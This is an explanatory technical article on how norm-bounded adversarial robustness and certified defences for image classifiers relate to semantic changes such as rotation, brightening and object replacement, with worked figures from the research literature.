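# What norm-bounded adversarial robustness says about semantic attacks on image classifiers

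## What are norm-bounded robustness and semantic attacks?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph one class from a fixed list, such as "goldfinch" or "hermit crab". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Someone can often change a photograph so that the network gives the wrong class while people still see the right one. Researchers call the changed image an adversarial example, and a classifier is robust to the extent that it resists such changes.

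Adding noise too faint to see may make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a goldfinch. Rotating the photograph by 30 degrees, or giving it the orange cast of evening light, may do the same, although anyone can still see the bird. Norm-bounded robustness, the usual measure, covers only the noise, because it limits how far pixel values may move. The rotation far exceeds that limit because it changes the pixel values along every edge. The rotation and the colour change are semantic attacks, which alter a property of the image that people can name.

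### Measuring a change in pixels

A computer stores a greyscale image as one number per pixel and a colour image as three, for red, green and blue. Each number usually ranges from 0 to 1. A change to an image is a list of the differences between the old and new numbers, and a norm turns that list into a single number for the size of the change.

Suppose an image has three grey pixels with the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and an attacker sets all of them to 0.5. The differences are 0.3, 0 and −0.4. Four norms are in common use:

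- ℓ₀ counts the values that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling a change does not double the count.)
- ℓ₁ adds up the sizes of the differences: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- ℓ₂ is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16: 0.5.
- ℓ∞ (ℓ-infinity) takes the largest single difference: 0.4.

The choice of norm determines what kind of changes an attacker can make. An ℓ₀ limit lets the attacker change a few pixels completely, while an ℓ∞ limit allows only small changes, but to every pixel.

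For any change δ to an image with d pixel values, the last two norms obey

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

In the example, this gives 0.4 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.69. The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one does when all values change by the same amount. With only three pixels, the two bounds are close. Photographs from ImageNet, the large collection used as the field's main test, usually enter a classifier at 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, so d is 150,528 and √d is about 388. An ℓ₂ change of 3.0 can switch nine of those values from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, the same change moves every value by less than 0.008, or about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

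A norm ball around an image contains every image whose difference from it has norm at most a chosen radius ε. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lies inside the ℓ₂ ball of radius √d · ε, where d is the number of input dimensions. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) warn against treating the two balls as equivalent. In high dimensions the ℓ∞ ball fills a vanishing fraction of the ℓ₂ ball, so the ℓ₂ ball will naturally contain more images that the classifier gets wrong. They suggest comparing balls of equal volume instead, which reduces the ℓ₂ radius to roughly 0.48 · √d · ε. They conclude that even with this correction, no norm is best for every task.

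### Robust accuracy, attacks and proofs

A model is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same prediction for every image in the norm ball around x. Norm-bounded robust accuracy is the share of test images on which the model is both correct and locally robust. For n test images x₁, …, xₙ with labels y₁, …, yₙ and a classifier f,

robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ],

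where the bracket counts 1 if the prediction matches the label and 0 if it does not. The minimum makes this a worst case: one image anywhere in the ball with a different prediction is enough to fail the test image. The label yᵢ belongs to the original photograph, and nobody labels the changed image afresh.

Checking every image in the ball is infeasible. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels and a limit of 8 brightness steps, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings, so the ball can contain up to 17^3,072 images. Researchers therefore use attacks to find an upper bound on robustness and proofs to find a lower bound.

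Projected gradient descent is the standard attack. The attacker computes how the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, responds to each pixel value, and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result has left the ball, the attacker replaces it with the nearest image inside. For ℓ∞ that only means trimming each difference back to ε. In symbols,

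xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ))),

where α is the step size, ∇L the gradient of the loss and Π the return to the ball. After a fixed number of steps the attacker checks whether the prediction has changed.

A single attack can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness, such as a badly chosen step size. AutoAttack is a fixed package of four attacks meant to reduce that risk. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the package as two variants of projected gradient descent, the FAB attack and the Square Attack. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, while the Square Attack tries random square patches and needs no gradients. A test image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

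*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates the difference on 50 test images. Plain projected gradient descent left one model at 58% robust accuracy, and two of AutoAttack's four parts brought it down to 52%. Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. One model on the leaderboard scored 71.28% against it and fell to 64.20% once evaluators added attack images made against a different model.

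A certificate is a proof that a classifier's prediction stays constant throughout a stated norm ball, so no attack inside that ball can succeed. Exact verification of a neural network is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases, and most practical methods fail to certify some images that are in fact robust. Other methods classify many noisy copies of an image and draw a statistical conclusion, which leaves a small chance of error; Mangal and colleagues put the customary confidence at 99.9% or more. For one model on RobustBench, the developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24% and AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy must lie between those figures. This narrow range is for a weak classifier, however, which labels only 44.73% of unattacked images correctly.

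Adversarial training is the most common defence. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model, usually with projected gradient descent, and then adjusts the model to classify the attacked images correctly. In effect, the developer minimises the average of the worst loss in each ball. Each attacked image keeps the label of its original, as in the evaluation.

### The usual radii

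A robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its norm and radius. Researchers have settled on a few combinations of the two for MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. The last column below shows how far each ball extends in ℓ₂, calculated using the inequality.

| Dataset | Pixel values per image | Norm and radius | Largest ℓ₂ change in the ball |
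|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | ℓ∞, 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ℓ₂, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.09 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | ℓ₂, 3.0 | 3.0 |

Each fraction is a number of brightness steps divided by 255, so 8/255 is about 0.031. The radius for MNIST is almost ten times as large, and some work uses 0.4.

RobustBench also uses a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. In April 2026, its top CIFAR-10 model had 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on unattacked images. An undefended model had 0% accuracy under attack and 94.78% on unattacked images. The model from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a 2018 paper that laid much of the groundwork for adversarial training, had 44.04% accuracy under attack. The newest entries date from 2024, so the top score may not be the best achievable in 2026.

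Croce and colleagues use a radius of 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet and 0.5 in ℓ₂ for CIFAR-10. With the ImageNet radius, the best model in a 2025 copy of their list had 59.68% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for an ordinary model. The remaining two rows of the table, 0.3 for MNIST and 3.0 in ℓ₂ for ImageNet, are values customarily used in research papers.

### Why researchers chose norms

Under the broadest definition, an adversarial example is any image made by an attacker for which the model's prediction differs from the human label. This definition does not mention a norm. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write it with a labelling oracle O, which stands for human judgement and returns the class that people would assign to an image, or "no class" if they cannot name one.

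That definition captures what people care about, but it is very hard to use. An attack program may try thousands of changes to one photograph, and someone would have to look at each of them. As a substitute, researchers limited the size of the change and assumed that every image within the limit keeps the original's human label. Under that assumption, an attacker can search those images by arithmetic alone, and a prover has an exact set of images to reason about.

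Mangal and colleagues defend norm balls partly because they see no good alternative for proofs. They think nobody can give a general definition, usable in a proof, of when two images mean the same thing. A second neural network could judge the similarity, but an attacker could then fool that network and the classifier together. They also acknowledge complaints that the norm-bounded attacker is both too weak and too strong. Real attackers have no reason to respect a pixel limit, but few of them control every pixel of the image that reaches the model.

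The assumption about labels holds only if the radius is small enough, and the early radii were chosen without measuring where people start to give a different answer. Fawzi and colleagues trace the history. The 2014 paper that first reported the phenomenon in neural networks measured changes in ℓ₂ and derived no radius. A 2015 paper used ℓ∞ and argued that a change smaller than the precision of the image file, 1/255, cannot alter what the picture shows. It nevertheless allowed much larger changes on MNIST, because the digits are almost purely black and white. Fawzi and colleagues themselves used a tenth of the average distance from a training image to the nearest training image of the other class. They call all of these choices proxies for what researchers want to capture, which is whether people notice the change and whether the class changes.

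### Two senses of "semantic"

The word "semantic" has two meanings in this literature, and they are close to opposites.

Jain, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Semantic Adversarial Examples with Differentiable Rendering*, use "semantic" for changes that preserve the image's class. They write the changed image as τ(x, θ), where τ is a transformation and θ holds its settings, such as an angle of rotation. The attacker looks for a small θ that alters the prediction. If τ is differentiable, the attacker can reuse projected gradient descent to adjust the angle or the colour instead of the pixels. They tested this on a system that detects cars in computer-generated street scenes, varying the cars' colour, position, orientation and shape, along with the weather and the foliage. A small θ can still produce a large difference in pixels, and changing these properties does not always preserve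 the class. Large settings twisted some cars into shapes that no longer resembled vehicles, so the team still needed human judgement, and three people independently inspected the images before the limits were fixed.

Tramèr and colleagues use "semantic" for a change of the class itself, as when they replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple. A good classifier should respond to that change but ignore a rotation. Of the two, only the rotation is a semantic attack in the sense of the goldfinch example at the start.

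If we treat the human label as correct, each meaning corresponds to a different kind of error. Suppose the classifier f labels the original image x correctly, and let x′ be the changed image.

- In a **sensitivity example**, people give x′ the same class as x, but the model's prediction changes: O(x′) = O(x) and f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- In an **invariance example**, people give x′ a different class, but the model's prediction stays the same: O(x′) ≠ O(x), O(x′) is not "no class", and f(x′) = f(x).

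The faint noise and the rotation both produce sensitivity examples when they succeed. Tramèr and colleagues created an invariance example by changing only 20 pixels to turn a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models that were too insensitive to the change still predicted 3. Their formal definition of a sensitivity example requires only that the prediction change within the radius, and it assumes that the human label stays the same. This assumption should be explicit because an attacked image may be invalid, showing another class or nothing that people can name. A changed prediction on such an image isn't necessarily a mistake, but the formula for robust accuracy counts it as one.

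Robust accuracy covers only images within a fixed pixel distance of the originals, while both kinds of error depend on what people see. A robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 does not show how the model will classify a rotated goldfinch far outside that ball, or whether the ball's radius is smaller than the class-boundary distance, the size of the smallest change that makes people name a different class.

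## What does robustness in a small ball guarantee?

Suppose the radius is small enough that people would give every image in the norm ball the same class as the original photograph. Then the oracle satisfies O(x′) = O(x) for every x′ in the ball, which also rules out images that people cannot name. A classifier that changes its prediction within the ball makes a mistake, because the correct class is the same throughout.

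### Robustness as a requirement

If a classifier f is correct on every image x′ in the ball, then f(x′) = O(x′) = O(x), so its prediction is constant. A classifier whose prediction varies must therefore be wrong somewhere in the ball. If the prediction is constant and f also classifies the original image x correctly, then f is correct on the whole ball. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that meet both conditions, so in a small ball it is exactly the share around which the model makes no mistakes.

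Mangal and colleagues accordingly call resistance to norm-bounded attackers a "minimal requirement" for using models where security matters. Ordinary accuracy does not meet this requirement by itself, as Fawzi and colleagues show with a toy task. Each image contains a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel of a vertical-line image is also brighter by a tiny amount a, and every pixel of a horizontal-line image is darker by a. People go by the direction of the line. A linear classifier can ignore it and add up the pixel values:

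f(x) = (1/√d) · Σᵢ xᵢ − 1.

The line always adds √d to the sum, so f equals +√d · a for every vertical-line image and −√d · a for every horizontal one. The classifier therefore labels every image correctly, but darkening a vertical-line image by slightly more than a per pixel flips the prediction. For 5-by-5 images with a = 0.01, this is an ℓ₂ change of just over 0.05, far too small to turn a vertical line into a horizontal one.

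A classifier can also be perfectly stable but usually wrong, for example if it gives every image the same class. On a test set divided equally among ten classes, such a classifier has a robust accuracy of 10% at any radius.

### Changes below pixel precision

To apply this argument, we have to know that the human label stays the same throughout the ball. We know this for changes smaller than 1/255 because they are below the precision of the image file. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that, for problems with well-separated classes, a classifier has no good reason to respond to such a change because the camera or file would not have recorded it.

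Changes of about this size can still fool a network. Goodfellow and colleagues altered the prediction of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, with a change the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. They explain that many small effects add up. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker moves each of n inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. For 150,528 inputs, each moved by one brightness step (ε = 1/255), the sum grows by about 590 times m.

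The precision argument, however, establishes the label of only one 8-bit file in the ball, the original photograph. Two different 8-bit files differ by at least 1/255 in some value, so no other file lies strictly within 1/255 of the photograph. The usual ImageNet radius of 4/255 allows up to nine settings per value, so the ball can hold as many as 9^150,528 files. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST radii are larger.

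At radii like these, only human perception can justify assuming that the label stays the same throughout the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues relied on this justification when they allowed changes of 0.25 on MNIST, reporting that people could read the changed digits without difficulty. This does not show that people could also read digits that an attacker had deliberately altered to look like other digits.

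### What lies outside the ball

Now take a model with perfect robust accuracy in a small ball, and consider what else can happen to an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Someone brightens it by adding 0.1 to each of its 150,528 values. (Assume that none was above 0.9, so nothing is cut off at white.) People see the same bird in slightly better light. The sizes of the change are

‖δ‖∞ = 0.1 and ‖δ‖₂ = 0.1 · √150,528 ≈ 38.8.

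The brightening's ℓ∞ norm is over six times the usual radius of 4/255, and its ℓ₂ norm is about thirteen times the usual radius of 3.0. The image could be brightened by at most four of the 255 brightness steps while staying inside the ℓ∞ ball, and by just under two while staying inside the ℓ₂ ball.

Moving the picture one pixel to the right is even harder to notice. The shift changes nothing where the colour is uniform, but across a sharp edge between black and white it changes a value by nearly 1, about 64 times the ℓ∞ radius. Each pixel has three colour values, so an edge only three pixels long can produce an ℓ₂ distance of about √9 = 3, which is the whole ℓ₂ radius. A full-height edge produces a distance of √672, or about 25.9. Even with softer edges, the shifted image is outside the ℓ∞ ball if two neighbouring pixels differ by more than four brightness steps.

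*Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations and translations, which people barely notice. The paper attributes the mismatch partly to norms treating all pixels alike, while pixels on edges and in salient regions matter more to people.

The ball is also tiny by volume. Suppose people gave the same class to every image in a ball with a 1% larger radius. Volume grows with the radius raised to the power of the number of dimensions, here 150,528, so the larger ball would have 1.01^150,528, or roughly 10^650, times the volume. This comparison overstates the practical problem, because almost all the additional images show the same goldfinch under slightly stronger static. It matters more that the ball leaves out brightened and shifted images, because cameras produce such changes all the time.

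Robustness inside the ball does not logically limit errors outside it. Given any robust classifier f, we can define a classifier g that matches f within ε of each test photograph and gives a wrong class everywhere else. Both have the same robust accuracy, but g misclassifies every brightened or shifted photograph of a goldfinch that falls outside the balls. Nobody would train g on purpose, and some of what real networks learn does apply beyond the ball, but only experiments can show whether that helps against semantic attacks.

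Even a small change can escape a guarantee if the guarantee uses a different norm. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, study cases in which neither of two balls contains the other. For ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ this happens when

√d · ε∞ > ε₂ > ε∞.

The usual ImageNet radii satisfy the condition, since 6.09 > 3.0 > 0.016. A guarantee for the ℓ∞ ball therefore carries over only to an ℓ₂ ball of radius 0.016, and a guarantee for the ℓ₂ ball of radius 3.0 carries over only to an ℓ∞ ball of radius about 0.008. When Croce and Hein attacked ordinary networks within an ℓ₁ ball and within an ℓ∞ ball, no adversarial example from either ball lay in the other.

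They then trained networks to be robust in both balls at once and derived guarantees for every norm in between. Their method relies on these networks being piecewise linear. If a linear classifier gives the same prediction throughout both balls, it also gives that prediction for every image on a straight line between them. Including these intermediate images can make the guaranteed ℓ₂ radius up to about 5.3 times as large for images the size of CIFAR-10's. The enlarged region still contains only images whose pixels are close to those of one photograph.

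### A lower bound on accuracy under attack

Inside the ball, certificates do give a strong guarantee. Mangal and colleagues define certified accuracy as the share of images that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at radius ε. They then allow an attacker to change each image in any way, even at random, provided that no change exceeds ε. Under their assumptions,

certified accuracy on the original images ≤ accuracy on the attacked images.

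The proof compares four probabilities for an image x and the attacker's change δ:

P[f(x + δ) = O(x + δ)]
= P[f(x + δ) = O(x)]
≥ P[f gives O(x) throughout the ball]
≥ P[f(x) = O(x) and the model certifies x].

The equality holds because the change doesn't alter the human label. The next step replaces the attacker's choice with the worst image in the ball, and the last accounts for robust images that the certifier fails to prove robust. Mangal and colleagues state the theorem with a strict inequality, but their proof supports only a non-strict one. The two sides are equal, at 100%, for a model that classifies and certifies every image correctly.

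The RobustBench model has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, so no attack within the stated radius can push its accuracy on those test images below that figure. The bound for new images needs an allowance for sampling error, which Mangal and colleagues calculate using Hoeffding's inequality. With 10,000 test images and 99% confidence, the allowance is about 1.5 percentage points.

The theorem comes with two assumptions:

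- **Separation:** any two images in the data with different labels are at least 2ε apart.
- **Constant labels:** the human label is the same throughout the ball of radius ε around every image in the data.

The proof's steps use only the assumption that labels are constant within each ball. This assumption requires separation, because if a 3 and a 5 are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap, and an image in the overlap would need both labels.

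Even when a dataset is separated, two nearby images can have different labels, because separation concerns only the distances between images in the dataset, and an attacker can make new ones. The 3 that Tramèr and colleagues turned into a 5 by changing 20 pixels may be much closer to that artificial 5 than to any 5 in the dataset. Mangal and colleagues cite measurements showing that standard datasets are separated, but these measurements do not establish the labels of artificial images.

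Adversarial training also depends on the label staying constant within the ball. Goodfellow and colleagues compare it to asking a labeller to label new images, except that a rule replaces the labeller and copies the label of a nearby training image. The copied label is correct only if people would give the new image the same label.

The theorem's bound can be too high if the true label changes within the ball. Suppose a model correctly classifies and certifies 80% of images, and for a quarter of these the ball also contains an image of another class. An attacker can submit those other images, and the model will give them the original images' labels because its predictions are certified not to change within the ball. Accuracy could then fall to 60%, below the bound of 80%. Tramèr and colleagues found a failure of this kind in a certified MNIST model.

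### Valid certificates for wrong labels

A deployed system receives images without knowing their true labels or where they came from. For this situation, Mangal and colleagues state a second theorem that if the model certifies an incoming image, that image is not an adversarial example. An attacker limited to ε must have started from an original within ε of the incoming image. The certificate covers that original, so the model gives both images the same class. This reasoning fails if the attacker made a larger change. Even when it holds, it shows only that the attack did not alter the prediction, which may already have been wrong.

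Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploit the assumption about the attacker's limit. Their Shadow Attack makes smooth changes in light and dark that are large in norm but look natural. It has no fixed radius. Instead, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

L(x + δ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ),

where L measures progress towards a certificate for a wrong class, and the λ values set the weight of each penalty. C keeps the overall colour levels close to the original. TV, the total variation, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, so the change looks like a soft shadow. Dissim penalises unequal changes to red, green and blue, so the picture becomes lighter or darker without shifting in hue.

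They first attack randomised smoothing, the noisy-copy method of certification, which predicts the most common class among the copies. Its certified ℓ₂ radius is

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of copies in the two most common classes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and the copies split 90% to 10%, R is about 0.64. The formula depends on how strongly the copies agree, and the true class does not enter into it. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore pushed 400 noisy copies towards the same wrong class at once. In one case the smoothed classifier labelled a black swan as a hook and issued a large certificate.

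The average certified radii were as follows.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Unmodified images | Shadow Attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels on attacked images had larger certified radii than the labels on unmodified images at every noise level. The ImageNet results are weaker at higher noise, but there the attack tried only ten target classes to save computing time. A user who trusted only images with large certified radii would not reliably screen out the attacked ones.

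Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies ℓ∞ balls by tracking, layer by layer, how far a change to the input could move the network's output. On nine small CIFAR-10 models built for a radius of 8/255, an average of 27.9% of natural images received a correct label and a certificate, while 33.1% of attacked images received a wrong label and a certificate.

None of this contradicts the proof, which guarantees only that the prediction is constant within a ball around the attacked image. That prediction is wrong, and the original photograph lies well outside the ball. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) gives the distances for two ImageNet photographs. Shadow Attack moved them by 13.28 and 12.94 in ℓ₂, while the certified radii around the attacked versions were 1.14 and 1.23. The first original also had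 a certificate, with a radius of 0.40. Certified balls with different predictions cannot overlap, so this original and its attacked version had to be more than 1.54 apart, and they were over eight times that distance apart.

The changes need not be as large as Shadow Attack's. Vo and colleagues changed only the parts of the picture that most influence the model, following the outlines of objects. On the same two photographs, they obtained certified radii of 1.23 with changes of 4 and 6. Participants in their user study picked these images over Shadow Attack's as more natural-looking in 58% to 74% of choices. Because the study compared only how natural the images looked, it is only indirect evidence that people would still name the original class.

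Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers often overstate what certificates guarantee. A certificate gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest image on which the prediction changes. If someone has already attacked the image, that nearest image may be one the model classifies correctly. Researchers running experiments know the true labels and can tell when this happens, but users of a deployed system usually cannot. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates for ℓp balls are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts.

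They illustrate the problem with a smoothed classifier that gives every possible image the same class with a share of 0.75. By the formula above, every image gets a certified radius of at least 0.67σ, whatever it shows. Certificates can even help attackers by showing them where not to search for adversarial examples. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

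## When does a ball contain images of another class?

Tramèr and colleagues define the class-boundary distance, the size of the smallest change that gives an image x with human label y a different class, as

ε*(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : O(x + δ) is neither y nor "no class" }.

The norm ball of radius ε around x contains an image of another class exactly when ε ≥ ε*(x). If ε is smaller, every change that would produce another class is too large for the ball. If ε is at least ε*(x), the smallest such change fits inside. (The ball includes images at a distance of exactly ε, and the minimum exists because there are only finitely many image files of a given size.)

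This definition does not count images that people cannot name. As an image of a goldfinch gradually fades into one of a pineapple, people may stop seeing a bird well before they start to see a fruit, and in between they would answer "no class". A ball with a radius slightly below ε*(x) can contain many of these invalid images, so ε < ε*(x) is not enough for the small-ball guarantee.

### No single distance for a dataset

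Class-boundary distance varies from image to image. A handwritten 1 needs only a short extra stroke to become a 7, but much more ink to become an 8. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) found that changing an image from one class to another was easier for some pairs of MNIST classes than for others, and concluded that it may be difficult to set one radius for all the data.

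For a given radius ε, the share of test images with ε*(x) ≤ ε limits the robust accuracy of a model that agrees with people on every nameable image. If the share is 5%, such a model would change its prediction somewhere in each of those images' balls, so its robust accuracy would be at most 95%.

The distance also depends on the norm. Take the handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change, and suppose each of those pixels switches fully between black and white. The change has an ℓ₀ size of 20, an ℓ₂ norm of √20 ≈ 4.5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 1. An ℓ₂ ball of radius 5 contains this particular 5, but no ℓ∞ ball with a radius below 1 does. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit would need a different route, such as shading many pixels grey. The inequality between the two norms carries over to the class-boundary distances:

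ε*∞(x) ≤ ε*₂(x) ≤ √d · ε*∞(x).

For ImageNet, √d is about 388, so knowing one of the distances tells us little about the other.

### Replacing a small object

Suppose an object in a 224-by-224 photograph fits inside a square 40 pixels wide. Someone pastes a different object over it, and the old and new values in the square differ by 0.3 in root mean square (the square root of the average squared difference). For comparison, two values picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by about 0.41 on this measure. The square holds 40 · 40 · 3 = 4,800 values, so

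‖δ‖₂ = 0.3 · √4,800 ≈ 20.8.

Spreading the same norm evenly over all 150,528 values changes each by 20.8/√150,528 ≈ 0.054, or about 14 of the 255 brightness steps. The picture becomes slightly lighter, darker or grainier, depending on the signs of the changes, but the original object is still visible.

The cost of a replacement grows in proportion to the width of the square, as the table shows for the same difference of 0.3.

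| Width of square | Share of the image | ℓ₂ norm | Same norm spread evenly, in brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pixels | 0.05% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 20 pixels | 0.8% | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| 40 pixels | 3.2% | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| 100 pixels | 19.9% | 52.0 | 34.1 |
| 224 pixels | 100% | 116.4 | 76.5 |

An ℓ₂ ball is most likely to contain images of another class when the object is small, because few pixel values then have to change. The usual ImageNet radius of 3.0 is large enough to add a square about 5 pixels wide, which is too small for most recognisable objects.

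Tramèr and colleagues made two such replacements in ImageNet photographs. Turning a goldfinch into a pineapple took an ℓ₂ change of 19, and turning a hermit crab into a strawberry took 22. By the calculation above, these norms correspond to squares about 37 and 42 pixels wide. Random noise with the same norms was imperceptible. A classifier that predicts "goldfinch" throughout a ball of radius 19 around the original photograph therefore misclassifies the pineapple, while one with a smaller guaranteed radius may still misclassify the goldfinch when imperceptible noise of that norm is added.

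Jacobsen and colleagues replaced a tennis ball in a photograph with a strawberry, which changed the image by an ℓ₂ distance of 23.2. Adding nearly imperceptible noise to the same photograph changed it more, by 24.3. The researchers admit that the strawberry picture is ambiguous because it contains two objects. In both papers, the researchers judged the edited photographs themselves and asked outside labellers only about MNIST digits. The distances are also six to eight times the usual radius of 3.0, so these pictures do not show that a ball of the usual radius contains images of another class.

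### Faint patterns across the whole image

None of these replacements would fit in the usual ℓ∞ ball, which has a radius of 4/255. If the values in a square change by 0.3 in root mean square, at least one changes by 0.3 or more, which is about 19 times that radius. The object's size makes no difference, because even a single pixel can't change from yellow to brown within the ball.

The ℓ∞ limit still allows every value to change at once, however, and the changes can form a pattern. Suppose each value moves up or down by 16 brightness steps. If the directions are random, the average brightness of a 10-by-10-pixel block typically moves by only 16/√100 = 1.6 steps, because most of the changes cancel. If the whole block moves in the same direction, its average moves by the full 16 steps. Coordinated changes can therefore produce stripes or blotches that stand out on a plain wall, while random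 noise of the same ℓ∞ norm looks like faint grain.

Such patterns matter most for classes that people recognise by texture or print. Tramèr and colleagues cite a change of 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet radius, that gives a cat the look of a shower-curtain print, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class. The example comes from *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018), which attacks classifiers by adding procedural noise, a computed pattern that graphics software uses to imitate natural textures. These attacks fooled ImageNet classifiers on up to 98.3% of images. However, a classifier, not a person, labelled the changed tabby cat a shower curtain. People may still see a cat behind the pattern, in which case the picture is an ordinary sensitivity example and lies on the original side of the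 class boundary.

The evidence for CIFAR-10 is somewhat stronger. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of up to 32/255, again four times the usual radius, could move an image from one class towards another.

### Too small or too large

The goldfinch shows why no ℓ₂ radius does everything we might want. Call the original photograph x and the pineapple version x₂, and let x₁ be the photograph brightened by 0.1, which is an ℓ₂ change of 38.8 if nothing is cut off at white. Suppose for the moment that the pineapple is the nearest image of another class, so that ε*(x) = 19. A developer can then choose among three ranges for the radius:

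- **Below 19:** The ball contains neither x₁ nor x₂. A robust model may still misclassify the brightened goldfinch.
- **From 19 to just below 38.8:** The ball contains the pineapple, so a robust model calls it a goldfinch. The brightened goldfinch remains outside and may also get a wrong label.
- **38.8 or more:** The ball contains both images. A robust model gets the brightened goldfinch right and the pineapple wrong.

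If some other image is nearer than the pineapple, the lower threshold moves down but the problem remains.

Tramèr and colleagues trace this dilemma to what they call distance-oracle misalignment. A distance is aligned with human labels if every image of x's class is nearer to x than every image outside that class. In symbols, for any images x, x₁ and x₂,

O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x) together imply dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂).

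The distance is misaligned if even one image of another class is closer to x than some image of the same class. A ball of any radius around x then either leaves out the same-class image or includes the image from the other class.

A model that is correct on x and robust in a ball containing x₂ is certain to get x₂ wrong. A model with a small guaranteed radius can still be right about the brightened goldfinch for other reasons, such as having seen many bright photographs in training. This difference is a reason to prefer the smaller radius and to test brightness separately when the class-boundary distance is unknown.

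Jacobsen and colleagues study an artificial task in which ε*(x) is known exactly. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and its class is the sphere it lies on. The nearest point of the other class is directly outwards or inwards, so ε*(x) is 0.3 for every point. Two random points on the inner sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, so a ball with a radius below 0.3 covers only a small neighbourhood of x on its own sphere.

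In a further test, a classifier that ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates still labeled nearly all ordinary test points correctly. An attacker can create a sensitivity example by sliding a point along the outer sphere, moving part of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the classifier labels it an inner point. An attacker can create an invariance example by lengthening an inner point in the ignored coordinates alone until it reaches the outer sphere, which leaves the prediction unchanged. The sensitivity attack fails on the inner sphere and the invariance attack fails on the outer one, so a developer who ran only one of them would miss the other kind of error.

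### Would a better distance help?

An aligned distance would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. If we had such a distance for ImageNet, we could store one labelled photograph for each of the 1,000 classes and give each new image the label of the nearest stored photograph. Alignment guarantees that the stored photograph from the new image's class is nearer than the other 999, so the label would be correct for every image that people can classify.

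Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images that it puts in the same class and 1 otherwise. This distance would not help in testing, because a ball of radius 0.5 around a goldfinch image would contain every picture of a goldfinch and nothing else. Measuring robustness in that ball would mean measuring accuracy on all possible pictures of goldfinches.

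The lemma rules out only perfect alignment over all images, including artificial ones. An approximate distance could still order the most important images correctly. For example, if we subtracted each image's average value before computing the ℓ₂ distance, the brightened goldfinch would be at distance 0 from the original. The pineapple would still be at least 18.7 away if the replacement covers 3.2% of the picture, because changing so small an area hardly affects the average. A radius of 3 would then cover any uniform brightening without reaching this pineapple.

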